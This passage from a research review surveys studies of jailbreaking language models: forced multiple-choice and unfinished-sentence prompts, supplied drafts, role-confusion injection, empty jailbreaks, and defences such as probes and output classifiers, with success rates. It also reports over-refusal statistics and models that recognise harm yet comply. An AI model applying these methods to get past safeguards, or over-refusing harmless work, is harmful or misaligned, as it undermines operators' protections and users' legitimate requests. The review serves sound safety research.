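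The English results fit this explanation less well, because the same added demand lowered the broader rate by only about 5 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78% to 6% in Chinese but from 70% to 50% in English, and DeepSeek fell only from 97% to 95% in English. The effect of F6 therefore depends on the language and the model as well as on what the prompt demands.

### What the options contribute

Several smaller tests narrow down the cause. Chen and colleagues took F5 in Chinese, where GPT-4o had a 31.0% success rate, and removed the four options while still asking for an answer and an explanation. The rate fell to 8.7%. When they kept the options but removed the request for an explanation, the rate was 30.0%. This result is hard to interpret, because the prompt then asked for the chosen option alone and the scoring rule excludes bare letters. They also shuffled the options. When GPT-4o complied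 both times, it picked the same content 66.7% of the time, against 25% by chance, which showed that position was not the main cause.

They also kept the harmful question but replaced the harmful options with harmless ones. Across four models and both languages, the severe rate was between 0% and 2%, compared with 26.7% to 71.0% with the original options. The models still chose an option most of the time, so the multiple-choice format does not by itself make a model produce harmful text. Harmful options also give the model harmful material to explain when it picks one.

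Adding a fifth option, a plain refusal, greatly reduced the success rate for most of the models tested with it. On the English F5 questions, the rate fell from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek, from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o. Evidently these models could still tell that the request called for a refusal, but seldom gave one when it was not on the list. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Its rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and it chose the refusal option in 2% of cases.

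The fifth option may also remind the model that it can refuse. A system prompt about safety brought GPT-4o down to the same 1.3% without changing the options. Both fixes are easy, so a developer hardly needs to know which explanation is right, but the answer affects the claim that the missing option was the cause.

### Questions written by other models

GPT-5 and Claude did well on the human-written questions but much worse on questions written by language models. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 more questions in Chinese. At F5, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 5.7% on the human-written questions to 56.3%, 95.7% and 99.7% on the three new sets. The rate against GPT-5 rose from 1.7% to 10.0%, 49.3% and 82.7%, and was highest on the questions GPT-5 had written itself. The fall in success rates after F5 also mostly disappeared.

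Some of these questions required no forcing. On the set that GPT-5 wrote, Claude's rate rose from 5.3% for the open question to 91.3% when the prompt just listed the options.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write questions closer to the boundary of what is harmful, but say that wording and directness may also contribute. If the questions are borderline, the high rates are less alarming than they look. A model could answer the open version with ordinary legal advice, which counts as a failure for the attacker, and then defend a mildly improper option in the multiple-choice version, which counts as a success. The severe rate would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues report only the broader measure for these questions.

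The study has other limits, most of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The seven formats differ in how strongly they force a choice and in how much elaboration they request, so no single factor explains the curve. All the questions are single-turn how-to requests. In a comparison with other jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, forced choice succeeded 70.0% of the time, against 37.7% for a well-known role-play prompt and 25.7% for a string found by computer search. But each method got only one attempt per question, and attackers who use such searches normally make many.

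### The same pressure on harmless requests

A format that discourages refusals should also discourage needless ones. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open-weight models three harmless labelling tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is and rating how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how a person of a particular gender, race, religion or disability status would label the text. An open version of the prompts allowed any reply, a stricter one asked for only the label, and the strictest also told the model that it had to pick a label.

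Over-refusal was most common in the offensiveness task, at 14.7% on average, and models generally over-refused open prompts more often. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open prompts in that task but only 17% of all prompts. Since the three degrees of strictness were about equally common, nearly all its refusals must have come from the open prompts. The same reasoning applies to Gemma2-9B, which refused 40% of the open prompts and 13% of all prompts.

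The two oldest models seem to show the opposite pattern. Llama2-13B refused 74% of the open prompts and 87% of all prompts, so it must have refused the stricter ones more often. Strictness also mattered less than this contrast suggests, since prompt wording had the smallest effect on refusal of the four factors compared statistically. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task and the persona.

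A developer who switches to a label-only format to stop a model from refusing to label offensive text may also lose refusals they want. Chen and colleagues tried to fix this weakness in Llama-3.1-8B by training it only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, but the model then refused harmless ones too. They next trained it on a mix of 210 harmful and 210 harmless examples in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless questions. This was a small pilot on one model, but it suggests that a model can learn to judge a question's content separately from its format.

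### Unfinished sentences

Grammar can also act as an informal forced format. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) took 210 harmful questions, removed the closing question mark and added a lead-in that needed completing. A refusal does not grammatically complete such a sentence. The attack success rate averaged 38.4%, compared with 26.4% for the complete questions.

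The models often did refuse, but late. Kim and colleagues found that harmful text tended to come before the end of the sentence and the refusal after it, so ending the sentence gave the model a chance to refuse. When the prompt also told the model to keep the sentence going, the refusal came later still. The type of lead-in made a large difference. Lead-ins that introduced a method or a numbered structure worked best, while hypothetical and corrective ones did worse than the complete question.

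The size of the effect depends on the judge. For one type of lead-in on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 24.8% to 47.1% according to human judges, from 32.9% to 63.3% according to the study's main judge (a Gemma model), and from 5.7% to 18.1% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The main results also count any harm score above zero as a success, even though scores up to 0.2 are safe under the judge's instructions. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the average success rates to 13.8% for complete questions and 25.0% for incomplete ones, but the gap stayed at about 11 points.

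A more serious limit is that Llama's result may be a poor guide to ordinary chat use. Chat software normally wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Without those markers, the model continues the user's sentence, which is close to a prefill. In that setting, Llama's success rate rose from 32.9% for complete questions to 57.9% for incomplete ones. With the markers, it rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. Qwen3-4B does not fit this explanation, because its rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5% with the markers, a bigger increase than without them.

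Kim and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse abruptly, using 1,000 incomplete prompts with three kinds of lead-in. Refusals improved markedly for one kind and barely changed for the other two. For most kinds left out of the training, refusals improved little or got worse. The same training made Qwen3-4B produce harmful text more often. Qi and colleagues got better results by training Llama-2 to break off at random points in harmful answers, perhaps because random positions gave the model no fixed phrase to memorise.

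### What a forced answer says about a model's opinions

Researchers who study the political views of language models often want answers that the models tend not to give. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the most popular tool for this, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The paper found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

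Ten models took the test without being forced to give a valid answer. Four of them, including three versions of GPT, never gave one, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral-7B, did so only 75.8% of the time. Forcing a valid answer here mostly removes neutral responses rather than refusals. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95% stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63% argued both sides and only 6% declined to answer.

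Forcing also worked much better on some models than on others. Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly insistent prompts, the last two describing bad consequences for the user if the model did not choose. Mistral's older version gave a valid answer every time, while both GPT-4 versions gave hardly any. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned consequences. A ranking built from forced answers would therefore compare models under very different degrees of pressure.

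GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions when the researchers changed a word or two of the question. They then asked for a short piece of writing, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. In this task, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Since the writing task also demanded a stance, neutrality alone cannot explain the reversals. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people actually give them, checking how much the results depend on wording, and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

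Later studies disagree about how much a neutral option affects models' answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two choices were equal or that it depended. When the models stated their preferences directly, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. But in tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely shifted the measured preference by more than five percentage points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier studies that also conflict: one found that forced answers were close to random once corrected for the order and labels of the options, another that cultural effects were stronger without fixed choices, and a third that results with and without fixed choices largely agreed.

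Applying the formula for constrained decoding to a survey resolves some of this disagreement. Suppose a model would choose "agree" 6% of the time, "disagree" 4% and "it depends" 90%. If removing the neutral option only rescales the rest, a forced survey will record 60% agreement and 40% disagreement. The balance between the two sides is the same in both surveys, as *To Compare, or Not to Compare* roughly found. But the forced survey shows a clear majority for a view that the model would have expressed only 6% of the time with "it depends" available. Asking for a blog post changes the text that the model is continuing, so the formula no longer guarantees the same balance.

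## Does supplying more of the content raise compliance, and what does the model then add?

At the top of the ladder, users write most of the answer's substance themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes models comply more often, as one might expect when they have less left to withhold. Part of the difficulty is that people call a prompt "detailed" both when it only asks for detail and when it supplies nearly all of it. A reader might ask the companion to *The Salt Ledger* for a scene-by-scene account of the ending, or paste in notes on the last chapter and ask for a tidier version.

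### Demanding detail

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, tested a technique that rewrites a harmful request as a question a curious student might ask. One of its four components asks for a detailed explanation, and another, which is optional, adds a hypothetical framing. They tried it with 50 harmful requests on 22 models. On average, a rewritten request succeeded on 16.5 of the models, or 75%. On 17 models, the technique had the highest success rate of the five attacks compared. Its success rate was lowest on OpenAI's o3, at below 20%, and next lowest on Llama-3.1-8B, at under 60%.

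The technique applies its components together, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much the call for detail contributes. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the success, since the rewritten prompts averaged 25 words, while those of one rival attack averaged 986 words and succeeded less widely.

The scoring is also generous, because the main success rate counts any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the successful answers of the 12 most susceptible models, the average score for practicality was 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also had a model, and then human reviewers, check that an answer to each rewritten question would still serve the original purpose. But a student's question is a request for explanation as well as instructions, so some of the extra compliance may be due to the milder request.

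Demanding detail can also lower compliance, as it did in Chen and colleagues' forced-choice tests when the prompt asked for the specific process. The effect may depend on whether the demand makes the prompt look like a student's question or a request for instructions.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that the sophistication of the person asking had minimal influence on how models responded. Sophisticated users would presumably write more specific requests, so this is slight evidence against a general effect of detail on compliance.

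### Giving the model a draft to improve

Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) provide the best evidence that supplying content raises compliance, in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Content Concretization*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write finished programs for 350 malicious code requests, 50 from each of seven categories. In one condition the model received only the request. In the others it also received a draft that a smaller model had prepared in one to four rounds of refinement.

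| What the stronger model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 7.1% |
| The request and a draft after one round | 57.1% |
| After two rounds | 59.1% |
| After three rounds | 62.0% |
| After four rounds | 46.6% |

A program counted as a success only if it passed a keyword filter and then won a majority vote of three language models, which judged its malicious intent, accuracy, completeness and usability. This test is stricter than checking for refusal phrases.

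Nearly all of the increase came with the first draft. The second round added 2.0 percentage points (seven of 350 requests), which could easily be chance, and the third added 2.9, so making the draft more complete made little difference. Wahréus and colleagues traced the drop after four rounds to the smaller model, which often refused to do the last part of the drafting, so the drop doesn't show that the stronger model objected to a fuller draft.

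It is less clear why the draft helps. In earlier work, the researchers had noticed that models elaborate on existing harmful content more readily than they create it. A draft may change the task from producing something to improving it, or it may work somewhat like a long prefill, making further text of the same kind more likely. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more controls, such as a harmless draft of the same length. The researchers also developed their instructions by trial and error on requests from the same collection, which may have raised the success rates.

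The results give even less information about what the stronger model contributed. Nine language models compared the finished programs, and on average they preferred the three-round result to the one-round result 71.8% of the time. But someone who uses this method already has the draft, so the useful comparison is between the finished program and the draft. The stronger model has added little if the draft nearly works and most of the value if the draft is only a sketch, but the success rate counts both cases the same way. In a check of 20 finished programs from the four-round version, the average program passed 83.7% of its automatically written tests, and 30% of the programs passed all of them.

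### A false headline with and without a summary

Disinformation allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can keep the false claim constant and change only the amount of supporting material in the prompt. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) did this in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, using 20 false stories on subjects such as vaccines, elections and the war in Ukraine. They used two prompts that asked for a news article supporting the claim, one with only a headline and the other with an added paragraph of context and supposed facts. Ten models wrote three articles per story for each prompt, 1,200 in all, and members of the research team rated the 840 from seven of the models.

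When the prompt included the summary, the articles agreed with the false story more and disputed it less, and both differences were statistically significant. But the articles contained fewer new arguments in its favour. Vykopal and colleagues explain that the raters counted only arguments absent from the prompt, and that models given one tended to repeat those in the summary.

The study counted an article as dangerous only if it was well written, agreed with the false story and offered new arguments for it. Giving the model a summary therefore makes an article more likely to meet one of these criteria and less likely to meet another. Whether the summary makes the model more dangerous depends on whether the user wants it to follow the story faithfully or to come up with ideas.

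Overcoming refusals probably explains little of the increase in agreement. According to the human raters, five of the seven models never refused or added a disclaimer. Falcon refused to write 35 of its 120 articles, and ChatGPT refused 3. For most models, the summary changed the content of articles they would have written anyway. Some of the change came from facts the models lacked. Several had finished training before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and wrote implausible articles about it when they weren't given the summary.

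The models in the study are old, and the newer ones among them already seemed safer. Llama-2 refused to write 42 of 120 articles, according to GPT-4, which rated the models that people did not. GPT-4's ratings tended to show more safety behaviour than human ratings did, so the true number may be lower. The comparison would be more informative today, because more models now refuse requests that adding a summary might get them to accept.

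### When the model chooses the harmful content

A model can comply even when the prompt supplies none of the harmful content, and some such prompts work very well. In *Involuntary Jailbreak*, Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025) used a single prompt that contained no harmful question and had the model invent both the questions and the answers. They ran it 100 times on each model, requesting ten harmful and ten harmless questions each time. More than 90 of the 100 attempts succeeded on most of the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1.

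An attempt counted as a success if at least one of the ten answers was unsafe, so the success rate could be high even if most answers were safe. If each answer independently had a 21% chance of being unsafe, about 90% of attempts would succeed (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91). But Guo and colleagues also report that the average number of unsafe answers per attempt was consistently large for these models.

Several models labelled the invented questions as ones to refuse but answered them anyway. As with Kwon's prefills, recognising harm did not lead to refusal. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted the prompt, but they also often refused harmless questions when the researchers removed the harmful part of the task. Some weaker models avoided harmful answers only because they couldn't follow the instructions.

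The prompt did specify the form of the answers in detail, but it left their content open, which makes it nearly the opposite of a supplied draft. This suggests that controlling the form can be enough to get past safety training, even when the user supplies none of the content.

A user who leaves the subject open gets whatever subject the model picks, which in these tests was most often non-violent crime. A person with a particular purpose would have to specify more, and when the researchers named a topic, the number of harmful answers about it rose considerably. The judge classified answers only as safe or unsafe and did not check whether they were correct.

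Mindgard, a British AI security company, altered a widely shared prompt for making funny pictures and found that ChatGPT then produced sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. The BBC reported the finding in June 2026, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, and that the prompt never explicitly requested such content.

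An image model has to fill in everything that a short prompt leaves out, such as the setting, the people and what has happened to them, so harmful content can appear even when the request contains no harmful words. The news reports give no success rates and no comparison with a direct request, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### Answers with nothing in them

Whether the model chose the content or the user supplied it, a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much this had distorted earlier research. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were vague or incoherent. They called such cases empty jailbreaks, and built a test set of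 313 forbidden requests with a scoring rule meant to exclude them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to the request but provides nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Five human raters scored 1,361 responses so the researchers could compare automated judges with people. Searching for refusal phrases, then a common method, overrated the responses by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new rule, applied by GPT-4o-mini, overrated them by 0.01. In a larger test of 37 jailbreaks on three models, most jailbreaks scored far lower than their inventors had reported. But an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model, so the low scores don't prove the models were safe.

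Part of the explanation is that many jailbreaks make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model whose maker had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

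Empty answers still inflate success rates. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested harmful requests in different scripts, including Arabic written in Latin letters. Of 12,000 responses, 548 were on topic, but a second judge found specific harmful content in only 116 of those. Counting all 548 as successes would have made the success rate nearly five times as high.

### How much worse are jailbroken answers?

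A judge who reads a confident set of instructions often can't tell whether they would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by restricting something harmless. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers against the known solutions. Their measure is the share of the model's original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

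jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy leaves out refusals, so a technique that rarely works can still have a low tax. Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until one version works, it correctly solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a tax of 91%.

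Other techniques, such as showing the model many examples of compliance or adding a contrary instruction to its system prompt, largely preserved its accuracy. The loss of accuracy had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak succeeded, how hard the problems were or how large the model was. It also occurred when the refusals came from real safety training. When the researchers reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them, and jailbreaks that got it to answer reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

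The rewriting technique that lost 91% was among the most effective in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Those tests used different models and tasks, and also a different definition of quality. Their rule scores answers higher for being specific and convincing, so a wrong answer can still score well.

By 2026, jailbreaking reduced the strongest models' accuracy much less than before. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Across the models, the loss was larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly tested recall (12.0%).

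This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues' finding that size made no difference, but the attacks were different. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the text with a cipher, and stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Nikolić and colleagues used no ciphers and compared three sizes of one Llama generation.

The nine jailbreaks without ciphers are the closer comparison to content specification. They generally reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model stronger than Haiku 4.5. A draft, an outline or a demand for a table leaves the question readable, so it probably reduces a strong model's accuracy only slightly. Zhu and colleagues did find that accuracy fell further the more tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt, but those tokens were ciphers and elaborate instructions, whereas a good draft may contain part of the solution.

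### Measuring what the user learns

Accuracy is still the wrong measure of what a model adds when the user supplied the answer, because a model that copies out a correct text is perfectly accurate and adds nothing. Scores such as the one from Souly and colleagues have the same problem, since the judge is given only the forbidden request and the response. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so even a full score doesn't necessarily mean much uplift.

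Some newer scoring rules depend on the reader's starting point. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, gives a response zero for safety if it would bring a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. Applying that rule requires some idea of how close the actor was before reading the response.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned this idea into a formula. Let p₀ be the strength of the user's belief in the correct answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the strength afterwards. The leakage is

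p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the belief grew proportionally. It is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, although a person who is 0.9% sure of something can't do much with it. Multiplying by p₁ corrects for this. With logarithms to base 2, the smaller rise counts as about 0.03 bits of leakage and the larger one as 2.85.

Suppose the forbidden question is who burned the ledger in the novel. The probabilities are invented and describe how strongly a reader believes it was Ines.

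| What the reader has and what the companion provides | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: the reader pastes in the last chapter and gets a translation | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Completion: the reader has narrowed the suspects to two and gets the missing name | 50% | 98% | 0.95 bits |
| New information: the reader suspects ten characters equally and gets the name | 10% | 98% | 3.23 bits |
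| Empty answer: the same reader gets an eager but vague reply | 10% | 12% | 0.03 bits |

In the second and third rows, the companion may give the same one-word reply, "Ines", but the reply leaks more than three times as much to the reader who knew less, a difference nobody could work out from the reply alone.

Repetition can leak information if the model's refusals depend on whether the sentence is true, although it leaks nothing in the table. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that "Ines burned the ledger" is true and asks the companion to repeat it. If the companion will repeat any sentence, the reader learns nothing from its reply. But suppose the publisher has trained it to protect the ending, so that it refuses to repeat a true account 95% of the time and a false one only 5% of the time. A refusal then raises the reader's belief from 50% to 95%, which leaks 0.88 bits, nearly as much as supplying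 the name.

Glukhov and colleagues used a small language model as the attacker and measured its beliefs by the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The attacker questioned a larger model behind a safety classifier, either with an ordinary jailbreak or by asking a series of innocent-looking questions and combining the answers. With a Mistral model as the attacker, the innocent-looking questions leaked an average of 0.95 on biology, against 0.43 for the jailbreak, and the classifier flagged them less often. They also leaked more in the other three comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily have been due to chance. A user can therefore learn a restricted answer without the model producing a restricted output.

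The formula is harder to apply outside an experiment. A provider doesn't know what a user believed beforehand, and most requests have no short list of possible answers. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any system that limits leakage must limit what some honest users can learn, because attackers can use the same facts.

### What the user gains besides knowledge

Leakage measures only knowledge, but people also use models to save work. Someone who invents a false story, writes a summary and asks for a news article gets the article but learns nothing from it, so the leakage is zero. Vykopal and colleagues estimated in 2023 that generating all 1,200 of their articles with ChatGPT would have cost about $10, or less than a cent each. Writing the summary takes a propagandist little work, and a model that faithfully repeats its arguments in hundreds of different articles may be more useful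 than one that adds new arguments.

Malicious code falls somewhere in between. A user who supplies a draft already knows roughly how the program should work, but may not have the skill or time to finish it. Wahréus and colleagues put the cost of their method at 7.5 cents per request. For that price, an expert saves some hours of work, while a beginner gets a program they could not have written.

When a user has already supplied most of the content, the value of a model's response depends on the kind of harm. A dangerous recipe is harmful mainly because of the knowledge in it, so leakage, meaning the new information a response gives the user, captures most of the value. Propaganda does its damage through the text itself, so a model can add a great deal by writing it out a thousand times, even if the user learns nothing new.

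## How well do these effects hold across models and safeguards?

Most of these experiments tested a few models, often small ones, without the filters that commercial products use. Even so, the results varied a lot between models. Under forced choice, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from almost never complying to almost always complying, while GPT-5 barely changed. Since the effect depends so much on the model, it may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt and any checks applied to the answer before the user sees it.

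### Three models from one company

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model without safety tuning wrote the attacks, using four published families of attack. TAP and PAIR revise a prompt based on the target's replies, PAP rewords the request once to make it more persuasive, and h4rm3l applies fixed disguises. All four do more than specify an answer, but PAP is a fair test of how much wording matters because it makes only one attempt, without feedback.

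A scoring model first flagged apparent successes. Five models from five companies then evaluated each flagged response, and Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four of them classified it as harmful. The panel confirmed 94% of the flagged responses in one campaign and only 15.5% in another, so a study with a single judge could have reported very different rates. The panel was not given responses that the scoring model had missed, so the rates are lower bounds.

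| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP, leaving out empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, leaving out empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

(PAIR covered only part of the request set and did not run against Fable 5.1. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5.)

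Persuasion succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1. It worked on 597 of the 7,826 requests, about 18 times the 33 that worked against Fable 5, an earlier version of the same product. The worst subcategory was psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%), phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8 (26.7%), and misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%).

Some of the differences depend on how often a model returned any text. Fable 5 did so in only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. When empty replies are excluded, TAP succeeds about equally often against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but the gap under PAP remains. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a safety classifier may have caused some of them by blocking the reply before its first word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists additional safeguards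 in biology and cybersecurity, and cybersecurity is where the Fable models did best relative to Opus 4.8 (0.3% and 1.2%, against 9.2%).

A change of attacker might explain part of the gap. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer model to write the attacks. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the success rates, yet the rate for child-safety requests under TAP fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, so the attacker probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But persuasion may depend more on how well the attacker writes than a search with feedback like TAP does, so the size of the gap will remain uncertain until someone runs the newer attacker against Fable 5.

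The ranking also depends partly on how many judges on the panel must confirm a success. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but if one or two judges had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have ranked worse than Fable 5.1.

Franco also read a random sample of Fable 5.1's responses to PAP that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. In the experiments on the older Llama base model, a stock refusal phrase at the start usually kept the rest of the answer safe, but that evidently doesn't always hold for a 2026 model.

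### The same argument in a different style

The markers that chat software puts around text also identify its source: the operator, the user, a web page or other tool output, or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to give some of these sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models represent the source of a text largely according to its style, even when the marker indicates a different source. They call this role confusion.

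Their main attack works when a model mistakes part of a user's message for its own reasoning. They tested it on six OpenAI models, using the forbidden requests that Souly and colleagues had collected. The models gave harmful answers at most 4% of the time without the attack. The attack raised that rate to over 80% for o4-mini and two open-weight models, and to between 17% and 52% for three versions of GPT-5.

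When another model rephrased the inserted text to make the same argument without the stylistic resemblance, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made little difference, with absurd justifications succeeding 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

To test the explanation, Ye and colleagues trained probes to estimate, from a model's activations, which source the model was attributing a text to. On average, the probes gave a 79% probability that the model was treating the inserted text as its own reasoning, compared with 68% for its real reasoning. Rephrasing the inserted text lowered the figure to 29%. When the researchers grouped 626 attempts by this probability, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. A similar measure predicted when an AI agent would obey commands hidden in a web page, and the success rate rose from 2% to 70%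 as the measure increased.

Two prompts can therefore specify the same content and differ sixfold in how often they work. A success rate for "detailed prompts" depends partly on the phrasing the researchers happened to choose, so a study that compares a request with and without a specification should try several phrasings of both. The sixfold difference also suggests that a small rewording could remove most of the effect of some techniques.

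The finding is hard to reconcile with the prefill experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, in which nearly all the difference in results depended on whether the agreeing text was in the answer or in the user's prompt. A short phrase of agreement may have too little style of its own for a model to mistake its source, but neither study tested this. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest ones.

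### Do different prompts succeed for the same reason?

If every successful prompt changed the same feature inside a model, developers could monitor that feature and ignore the wording. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked for such a feature. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,800 attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

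Dictating the opening words was the most effective method on two of the five models, though its success rate was more than 60% on Qwen-2.5-7B and only 14% on Llama-3.2-3B. Other methods did better on the other three.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. When the test attempts used the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time on three models. The researchers then repeated the training, leaving out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except for the Mistral model, which had little safety tuning.

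Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The features do seem to affect behaviour, because shifting the activations in the direction a probe associated with success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and shifting them the other way worked about as well as extra safety training. But a probe's failure to transfer to other attack methods is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the probe may only have learned to recognise the methods in its training data. The probes also used activations from before the answer began, so they would miss anything the methods have in common later on, such as the model's tendency to continue an answer that opens by agreeing.

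Either way, developers face the problem that a detector trained on known kinds of prompt may not recognise a new kind.

### Classifiers that read the answer

Checking the answer avoids some of this problem. If the finished answer contains prohibited content, a safety classifier can block it without recognising whether the prompt dictated the first words, banned apologies or supplied a draft. This should work particularly well against dictated content, since a user who dictates content usually wants it to appear in the answer.

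Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built such a system. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example prompts and answers of each kind. Anthropic had these translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and used the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

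In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Human attackers are a harder test because they adapt. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Four of them got all eight answers, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another jailbreak borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question, so counting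 it as a success overstates what the attacker gained.

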